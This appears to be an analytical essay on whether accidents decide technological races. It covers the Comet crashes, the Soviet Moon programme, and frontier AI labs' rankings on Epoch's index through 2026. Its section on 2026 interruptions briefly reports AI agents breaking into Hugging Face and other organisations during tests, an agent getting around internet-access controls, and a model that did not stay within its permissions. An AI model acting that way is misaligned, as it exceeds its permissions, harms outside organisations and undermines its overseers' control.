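The Comet had serious problems before 1954. One aircraft ran off the end of a runway at Rome in October 1952, and another crashed on take-off at Karachi in March 1953, killing 11 people. Investigators initially blamed the pilots, but the wing also lost lift when the nose was too high, and de Havilland later reshaped it. In May 1953 a Comet crashed in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* says an Indian inquiry blamed severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft.

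On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely explanation, and engineers made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew permission for Comets to fly.

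### Why the cabin failed

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that metal fatigue had burst the cabin near Elba. In metal fatigue, repeated loads, each too small to break a part, start a crack and make it grow. The court could give no definite cause for the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage, the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), but fatigue was consistent with that crash too.

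An airliner's cabin stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises it. To save fuel, the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was therefore about 50 percent greater than usual, and the structure also had to be as light as possible.

British and international rules required a cabin strong enough for twice its working pressure, and de Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times. The company and the regulators believed that a cabin which survived a test at double pressure would not suffer fatigue at normal pressure. Experts began to doubt this in 1952, so in 1953 de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a front section of the cabin. The section lasted 18,000 cycles, far more than the 10,000 flights the company expected an aircraft to make.

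After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pumped up its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 the aircraft had made before the test.

De Havilland's section probably lasted six times as long partly because the company had already used it for the double-pressure test of the cabin's strength. At normal pressure, the stress at the corner of a window was about 43,000 pounds per square inch. Doubling the pressure should have raised it to 86,000, about 30 percent above the breaking strength of the metal. The metal stretched permanently at the corners instead of breaking, which reduced the stress there when the pressure returned to normal. This made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service.

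### Bad luck or a risk that any pioneer ran

The court heard that, among cabins built to the same drawings and under such high stress, the strongest could be expected to last at least nine times as long as the weakest. The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. The regulator's chief technical officer hesitated to blame fatigue because it seemed improbable that two aircraft would fail after only about a third of the life measured in the tank.

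Percy Walker, head of the structures department at Farnborough, thought a cabin that lasted 3,060 flights in the tank might last about 2,500 in service because of the extra vibration. Assume that 2,500 flights was typical, that 95 percent of cabins would last between a third of that and three times that, and that the logarithms of their lives were normally distributed. A fleet of ten would then have a 41 percent chance of at least one failure by the time each aircraft had made 1,000 flights, but only a 9 percent chance of two or more. By 2,000 flights each, the chance of at least one failure would be about 99 percent.

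These figures are rough, because a single test cannot show whether that cabin was typical. But they suggest that at least one Comet was almost certain to be lost fairly soon, although losing two so early was bad luck. The aircraft lost near Elba had averaged about 60 flights a month. At that rate, a fleet with 1,000 flights per aircraft would have reached 2,000 each in less than a year and a half. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reports Walker's conclusion that the flying life of the cabins would be "very short indeed".

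Metal fatigue was already a known problem. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will cause an airliner to crash. Engineers already tested wings for fatigue but worried less about cabins, because gusts load a wing many times during a flight, while a crew normally pressurises the cabin only once. Walker (1956), in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue*, wrote that the Comet tests had suggested cabin fatigue could be more critical than people had generally supposed.

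John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled representatives of American manufacturers telling him privately that the same thing would have happened to them if the Comet had not failed first. He had a reason to defend his company, but the court found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. The Comet's cabin exceeded the requirements that other manufacturers had to meet.

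Still, the risk varied between pioneers. De Havilland used thin metal because its engines were weak, and it did not measure the stress at the window corners directly. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report recommended much wider use of strain gauges (instruments that measure how far metal stretches) and of existing methods of calculating stress. A company with more powerful engines, or one that entered the market later, could have used thicker metal without knowing exactly why this was necessary.

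### What a better test might have changed

A small change to the fatigue test of 1953 might have saved the British lead. If de Havilland had tested a cabin section that it had not already stretched, the section might have failed after about 3,000 cycles, and the company would have discovered the problem before either crash. Avoiding the crash near Elba by luck would not have saved the lead, because another cabin would soon have failed.

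The aircraft would still have needed strengthening. No Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by July 1953, but some cabins might not have been safe for much longer. After the tank test in June 1954, engineers took about 18 months to get the first strengthened Comet 2 for the Royal Air Force into the air. If they had started in September 1953 and taken as long, strengthened Comets could have been flying by March 1955. Commercial Comet flights did not actually resume until 1958. Better testing might have given Britain another three and a half years as the only Western country with jet airliners in service. It might also have kept customers who cancelled their orders for the Comet 2 and Comet 3 after the crashes.

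Even without the Comet crashes, Britain would have faced competition from the Boeing 707 by 1958. Boeing had begun its prototype in 1952, before any Comet crashed, and invested $16 million in it without a committed customer. The American air force then bought more than 700 tankers based on the prototype, so Boeing gained experience at public expense.

The redesigned Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, 22 days before the Boeing 707 entered service. The first Comets had 36 seats, and the Comet 4 could carry about 80 passengers. The 707 could carry up to about 180 and was at least 10% faster, so it could provide about two and a half times as many passenger-miles per hour. A Comet 4 cost about £1.14 million ($3.2 million at the time), or $40,000 per seat. Pan American's 1955 order for 707s and similar Douglas DC-8s averaged about $6 million per aircraft, or $33,000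 per seat.

Range made less difference at first. BAE Systems' *de Havilland DH.106 Comet 3 and 4* says that the Comet 3 could not cross the North Atlantic but that the Comet 4 could fly nonstop from London to New York. In practice, headwinds forced westbound Comet 4s to refuel in Newfoundland. Early 707s often stopped for fuel too, but in 1959 airlines began flying a version with a much longer range.

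De Havilland delivered 76 Comet 4s between 1958 and 1964. BAE Systems puts the totals at 114 Comets of all models and 865 Boeing 707s. BOAC itself agreed to buy 707s in 1956. Britain might have had a rival similar in size to the 707, but in 1955 the government cancelled the Vickers V-1000, a large military jet from which Vickers planned to develop an airliner.

The fatigue failures therefore explain why Britain gained so little from its lead between 1954 and 1958, but probably not why Boeing dominated the 1960s. Several more years of sales might have paid for a larger British jet, as a supporter of the reinforcement view could argue, but Boeing would still have had its military orders and a much bigger home market. The failures also helped Boeing and Douglas, which could learn from the published findings without suffering the crashes themselves.

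### The Soviet lead in space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched its own less than four months later, but it weighed only 14 kilograms, compared with Sputnik's 84. Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth on 12 April 1961, ten months before the American John Glenn orbited it. Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk in March 1965, and an American made one 11 weeks later.

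These leads were short, and they came partly from a rocket that Korolev had designed to carry a heavy nuclear warhead. A Moon landing required a far larger rocket. The table shows when each side reached the main milestones.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision to attempt a landing | May 1961 | August 1964 | 38 months |
| First docking of two spacecraft | March 1966 | October 1967 | 19 months |
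| First launch of the Moon rocket | November 1967 | February 1969 | 15 months |
| First crew to circle the Moon | December 1968 | Never | – |
| First landing | July 1969 | Never | – |

The United States had arguably moved ahead before Korolev died in January 1966. Between March 1965 and November 1966 it flew ten crews in its Gemini spacecraft, while no Soviet crew flew between March 1965 and April 1967. In December 1965 two Gemini spacecraft met in orbit, and one of their crews stayed up for two weeks, nearly three times the Soviet record.

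### What Korolev could have changed

Korolev died on 14 January 1966 during an operation in Moscow. A successful operation would have been a small change to the course of events, but the surgeons found an unexpected tumour, so he might not have lived much longer even if he had survived it.

Korolev's survival would not have removed the other causes of the Soviet defeat. Apollo, the American Moon programme, took eight years and two months from the decision to the landing. If the Soviet Union had taken as long after its own decision in 1964, it would have landed in the autumn of 1972. This slightly exaggerates the delay, since Korolev's engineers were already working on a large rocket before the decision, but they would have needed to save more than three years to win.

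Rivalry also divided the Soviet effort. The United States ran its programme through one agency, NASA, but the Soviet Union relied on competing design bureaus. It pursued two lunar programmes at once. One was to fly a crew around the Moon on the Proton rocket, which Vladimir Chelomei's bureau had designed, and the other was to land on the Moon with Korolev's N1. Korolev had also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, over which fuels to use. He turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov for the N1's engines instead, though Kuznetsov's bureau had mostly made aircraft engines.

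Kuznetsov's engines were relatively small, so the N1's first stage needed 30, while the first stage of Saturn V, the American Moon rocket, had five. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 26 percent with 30 engines and 5 percent with five. The N1 could fly without a few of its engines, but it depended on a control system to shut them down safely. On its first flight, that system mistakenly shut down two engines within seconds, and the rocket failed about a minute later.

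The Soviet programme also had less money. Apollo cost about $25 billion. Estimates for the Soviet landing programme are in the billions of roubles, which are hard to convert into dollars, but the difference in resources is clear from the testing. NASA fired each Saturn V first stage on the ground before flight. The Soviet Union never built a test stand for the N1's complete first stage, so engineers had to look for its faults in flight. Doing without the stand saved time as well as money. The N1 first flew four and a half years after the Soviet decision to attempt a Moon landing, compared with six and a half years for Saturn V after the American decision. But all four N1 launches failed, the last in November 1972.

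Korolev had accepted the N1's 30 engines and the lack of a full test stand before he died. His successor, Vasily Mishin, had less political influence, so Korolev might have won more money or forced the bureaus to cooperate had he lived. Even then, he probably could not have produced a working N1 and a lander by July 1969.

He might have made more difference to the race to fly around the Moon. In September 1968 an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, carried tortoises around the Moon and returned them to Earth. The American crew of Apollo 8 reached the Moon three months later. With somewhat better management or a little more luck, the Soviet programme might have sent cosmonauts around it first. The accident view is therefore more convincing for the first crewed flight around the Moon than for the landing.

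### A fire that did not cost the Americans the race

On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen, in which materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and no American crew flew for more than 20 months.

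This accident probably disrupted the American programme more directly than Korolev's death disrupted the Soviet one. It killed a crew and stopped crewed flights, while Korolev's bureau continued to work under his deputy. But the fire did not delay the landing by the full 20 months, because engineers could redesign the spacecraft while their colleagues finished other parts of the programme. Saturn V first flew in November 1967, and the lunar lander did not carry a crew until March 1969.

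The Soviet Union also had a fatal accident soon afterwards. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1, a new spacecraft, failed. The next Soviet crew did not fly until 18 months later, so the delays from the two accidents partly offset each other.

By 1969 the American lead was large enough to survive another shock of the same size. A further delay of 20 months would have moved the landing to March 1971, when the Soviet Union still had no working Moon rocket. Even a delay of 40 months would have moved it only to November 1972, when the N1 failed for the last time.

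The fire and the N1 failures are imperfect examples of chance, because the race helped cause them. NASA was hurrying to land before 1970, and the Soviet programme skipped tests partly because it had started late. Korolev's death is a much clearer case of an outside shock, but it probably had less effect on who landed first.

### Accidents that people forget

The Comet crashes and Korolev's death are famous partly because the leader lost. People are less likely to remember an accident if the leader recovered, and governments may hide it. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad, killing dozens of people. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air, much like the fire that later killed the Apollo 1 crew. Gagarin flew 20 days later. The Soviet government concealed both accidents for decades. If it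 had lost the race to put the first person in space, historians might now blame one of them.

Three Boeing 727s crashed in the United States within three months in 1965, and a fourth crashed off Japan in February 1966, but Boeing went on to build more than 1,800 of the aircraft. A series of fatal crashes early in an aircraft's career therefore need not end it. The comparison with the Comet is not exact, because investigators did not find a similar structural flaw in the 727.

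Choosing cases because the leader lost can make accidents seem important even if they have no effect. Suppose 120 of 200 technological leaders suffer a severe accident.

| | Severe accident | No severe accident |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 120 | 80 |
| Lost their lead within ten years | 24 | 16 |
| Share that lost | 20% | 20% |

In this example, accidents make no difference to the chance of losing. But a historian who studied only the 40 reversals would find that 24 of them, or 60 percent, followed an accident. If accidents doubled the risk, 48 of the 120 leaders that had accidents would lose, and 75 percent of reversals would follow an accident. Telling 60 percent from 75 percent reliably would take about 60 reversals. The historian would also need to know how common accidents were among the leaders that stayed ahead.

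A fair sample would begin with a list of leaders chosen before anyone looked at how their leads ended, as Sutton chose his Japanese industries. Researchers would follow each leader for the same number of years and include those that had no accident. They would have to measure an accident by its immediate damage, such as months of work lost. If they counted only accidents that seemed important afterwards, the outcome would influence the sample again. Accidents to the followers matter too, as Soyuz 1 shows.

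Researchers would also need to know how large each lead was when the accident happened. Nobody appears to have assembled such a sample for technological races. Civil aviation would be a good place to start, since investigators publish reports on fatal crashes whether or not the manufacturer recovers.

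## Turnover at the frontier of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence offers a fairer sample than aviation or spaceflight, because the research organisation Epoch AI has scored the leading models by the same method, regardless of what later happened to the companies that made them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took first place, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

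The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. But seven of the 17 new leaders were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. If a company replaces its own leading model every two months, each model leads only briefly, even if no rival comes close.

### What the index measures

The index treats general capability as a single hidden quantity. For each benchmark, a fitted curve gives a model's expected score at each level of capability. A test that nearly every model passes or fails reveals little about which is better, so the ranking of strong models depends mostly on the harder tests. Only differences between index scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

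The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score has since risen linearly, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a one-point gain takes about 26 days.

### Companies change places less often than models

The table groups the record-setting models by company. It leaves out one pair of leads that began and ended on the same day.

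| Company in front | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI | 29 February 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 112 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
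| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still in front on 16 June 2026 | 187 |

By this count, the lead changed companies eight times, compared with 17 changes of model. The count rises to ten if it includes 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.55, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.85. Both beat the previous record of 154.72, so the lead arguably passed to Anthropic and back to OpenAI within a day.

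Whether the lead changed an eleventh time depends on the edition of the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results, and the table it published with its study of GPT-4's lead has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores, about 158 to 170 and 158 to 169, overlap almost completely.

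The lead briefly reversed again in September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave scores of 166 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so Anthropic led for two days.

Time spent in the lead gives a very different impression from the number of lead changes. OpenAI led for at least 80 percent of the period from March 2023 to June 2026, and for 93 percent of the time from September 2024, when it regained the lead from Anthropic. This doesn't prove a lasting advantage, because in the coin-tossing contests that Feller studied, one of two equal sides would lead at least 93 percent of the time in about a third of long games. The comparison is also biased in OpenAI's favor, because it starts on the day OpenAI went ahead.

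The lead on this index has always belonged to an American company, whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*.

### Release dates can reverse the true order

Companies continue their research between model releases. Suppose two laboratories each gain 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Each releases a model every four months, and their releases alternate, so a new model comes out every two months. The leader's research is always one month ahead.

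| Month | Who releases | Leader's latest public score | Rival's latest public score | In front publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader | 100.00 | 96.25 | Leader, by 3.75 |
| 2 | Rival | 100.00 | 101.25 | Rival, by 1.25 |
| 4 | Leader | 105.00 | 101.25 | Leader, by 3.75 |
| 6 | Rival | 105.00 | 106.25 | Rival, by 1.25 |

When the rival releases its model, the leader's public model is two months old. Two months of progress adds 2.5 points, and the leader's true advantage is only 1.25 points, so the rival takes the public lead. That lead changes hands six times a year, and each laboratory holds it for half the year, even though the leader's research stays ahead throughout.

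The rival appears to take the lead whenever its true delay is shorter than the time since the leader's last release. In this example, the leader would need to be more than two months ahead to always stay in front. If the rival picked its release dates at random, a leader one month ahead would still lose first place in 75 percent of cycles, and the rival would be in front 28 percent of the time on average.

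The changes of place hide the leader's true advantage, but it can be calculated from the margins. The leader is ahead by 3.75 points after its own releases, and the rival is ahead by 1.25 points after its releases. Half the difference between these margins is 1.25 points, which is exactly the leader's true advantage. The calculation is less exact for real laboratories, because they neither improve steadily nor release on schedule.

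### Models released in the same week

Release dates matter much less when two companies publish within days of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic did so at least four times between August 2025 and September 2026. The last column converts OpenAI's margin into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Days apart | OpenAI's margin | Margin in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
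| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 5.7 points | 5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0.3 points | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 5.0 points | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 2 points | 7 weeks |

OpenAI led each time, but the size of its lead varied widely. If these swings were all real, the gap would typically change by about seven points in a year. Under the random-walk benchmark, a two-point lead would then have nearly an 80 percent chance of disappearing within a year through luck alone. If the true swings were half as large, the chance would still be about 59 percent. Three swings are far too few for a reliable estimate, and scoring errors account for some of the movement.

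Some of the turnover also reflects what the companies chose to release. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced a stronger model than Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, but had made it available only to selected partners. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed it at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch gives 156.3 for Opus 4.7 and 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the public leader until 23 April. The two versions may not use the same scale, but if the scales are close, Anthropic had the best announced model for part of that month while OpenAI led the public ranking. On the same assumption, OpenAI's four-month margin over Opus 4.7 would shrink to about eight weeks over Mythos Preview.

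### What the interruptions of 2026 cost

In 2026, safety incidents interrupted work at both companies. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which took the index record.

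Frontier models improve by about half a point in two weeks. Astra led Fable 5.1 by about two points, so it would have taken about another seven weeks with all of OpenAI's research halted to erase that lead, assuming that Anthropic continued its own. The actual pause probably set OpenAI back by less than half a point, because it stopped only one kind of training. Engineers could still work on other parts of the system, as Apollo engineers did after the fire.

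Anthropic also had an interruption that summer, after its models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day. If the two companies lost similar amounts of time, the gap between them hardly changed.

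The companies are likely to have such accidents at around the same time, because they train similar agents and test them in similar ways. If accidents typically set each company back by one month, they typically change the gap between two companies by 1.4 months when the setbacks are independent, but by only 0.6 months when the setbacks have a correlation of 0.8. The incidents also only partly fit the definition of chance, because pressure to release capable agents quickly may have contributed to them.

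OpenAI's second interruption was more serious. On 20 September, an agent in training got around controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with much of its testing and use of them, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

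The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have if GPT-6.1 had appeared in October. OpenAI's usual pace gives another estimate of the delay. Its record-setting models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro came out 28 to 65 days apart, with a median of 56. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days, nearly three weeks longer than the median.

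A delay of two and a half to seven weeks corresponds to between 0.7 and 1.8 points. That could have determined which company led in February, when 0.3 points separated them, but not in August 2025 or, on public scores, in April. The effect is also smaller than most of the swings between the paired releases. On this evidence, the pauses have moved the gap less than ordinary variation in how good each new model turns out to be.

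A competing index suggests that OpenAI fell behind that autumn, though the shelved release was not the original cause. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first by the end of September. Anthropic had launched it on 22 September, before OpenAI announced its pause. In November, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's best model second. GPT-6.1 might have put OpenAI back in first place in October, but nobody outside the company can test that.

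Government action can suddenly affect one company more than its rivals. In *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Gangwar (2026) mentions that Anthropic had previously withdrawn Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A company that withdraws a finished model loses customers and revenue immediately, but its researchers can keep working. Its technical position would suffer later, if lower revenue meant that it could buy less computing power.

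### Followers keep pace without closing the gap

Epoch's scores show no sign that Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model, which scored 142.0, a level that an American model had passed 5.3 months earlier. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, a level that an American model had passed six months earlier. Over the same year, the distance from the top score grew from about five points to eight.

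Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have a similar record. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in an October 2025 study. At 14 points a year, the open models' average gap of eight points would take nearly seven months to close. The lag was shorter because the frontier had recently moved faster, gaining almost 11 points in the six and a half months before late April. In cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October 2026.

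These lags may be underestimates. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively.

A steady lag still needs explaining, because it lasts only if the followers improve as fast as the leaders. Copying is one possible reason, since it can hold a gap steady without closing it. The computing power used in training gives this explanation some support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months before, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a seventh of the computing power to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and some of the saving comes from better methods that the leaders can use too. Epoch AI also found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of AI chips being smuggled into China through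 Malaysia, which would help followers do their own research.

The length of the lag behind the frontier, whatever maintains it, limits how long any achievement stays exclusive. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models.

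Accidents threaten the American lead less than they threaten the lead of any one American company. If OpenAI had never released a model, Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been in front in June 2026. Without Anthropic's models as well, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have beaten China's Qwen3.7-Max by about two points, or seven weeks. Chance could put China in front only if several American companies suffered setbacks at once, which could happen if a government order stopped them all or a war cut off their supply of chips.

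### Whether better AI helps the leader pull away

If the reinforcement view is right, a company with better models will use them to speed up its research. Both leading companies report signs of this. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. A later Anthropic post estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

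None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code is only one part of research, and an AI that leads a quarter of the projects might be leading the easiest quarter. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Use can grow that fast without results growing at a similar rate, especially when it starts from a low level.

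METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too broad to provide much evidence. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work itself. These criticisms make the size of AI's effect on research more uncertain, but they do not show that it is small.

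The top score has risen in a straight line, which gives little sign of a recent acceleration at the frontier. A straight line on this scale can still mean rapid growth in what models can do. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR. On that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year would make the tasks about seven times longer each year. But feedback strong enough to speed up progress should eventually bend the line upwards.

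Even if AI progress accelerated, that would not show that the leader was pulling away, because rivals also use AI in their research. Whether the lead grows depends on how much more the leader's models speed up its research than rivals' models speed up theirs. If each extra point of capability speeds up research by 1 percent, and progress otherwise runs at 14 points a year, a two-point lead grows to about 2.3 points in a year. If each point adds 5 percent, the lead doubles to about four points. Swings of three to five points between releases would hide the smaller effect, but the larger one might be visible after several years of data.

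Selling the models weakens this mechanism, because a rival's engineers may be able to use the leader's product. Keeping the best model private would strengthen it, as in Kokotajlo's argument about secret discoveries.

Revenue is another source of reinforcement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which more revenue pays for more computing power. He estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would match OpenAI's revenue in about a year if it started with a third as much. The reinforcement was therefore stronger for Anthropic, which was usually second on Epoch's index, and this would tend to narrow the gap. Such a process helps the leader only if the most capable company also attracts the most customers.

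In the RAND model, the outcome depends on whether such feedback outweighs the spread of technology. Public data do not yet show whether it does among the leading companies. The lag between American and Chinese models has stayed near half a year, which suggests that neither effect clearly outweighs the other there either.

### What public scores leave out

Outsiders often cannot test a company's best model. GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared in the public rankings, yet OpenAI could still learn from building it. A shelved release can therefore make a company's lead look smaller even though its researchers are as far ahead as before. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that nobody could independently evaluate Anthropic's Mythos 5 because the company had not released it publicly. Testers could evaluate Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, but it sometimes passed their questions to the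 weaker Opus 4.8, as it did on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the later Fable and Mythos are likewise one underlying model with different safeguards.

A single score also hides strengths in particular fields. Epoch AI reported that when GPT-6 Astra took the overall record, it scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering may matter more for speeding up AI research, so the company in second place overall could have had the more useful lead.

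The choice of tests can also change the order. Vellum reported that on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, Astra scored 61.2 and trailed three Anthropic models, including Fable 5.1, which led it by 4.5 points at 65.7. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September 2026, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 each.

These scores also do not measure how many copies of a model a company can run. According to Epoch AI, the TPU chips that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, double that of the TPUs it shipped in the second quarter. Google designs and uses these chips, so its prospects may be better than its models' ranking suggests. With enough computing power, a company with a slightly worse model can run more experiments and serve more customers than the leader.

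Cost has a similar effect on deployment. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's November models, came within half a percent of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. For a company automating thousands of routine jobs, the cheaper model is probably the better one. Ding's argument about machine tools applies here too, since a country could gain more from using a second-best model throughout its economy than from having the best one.
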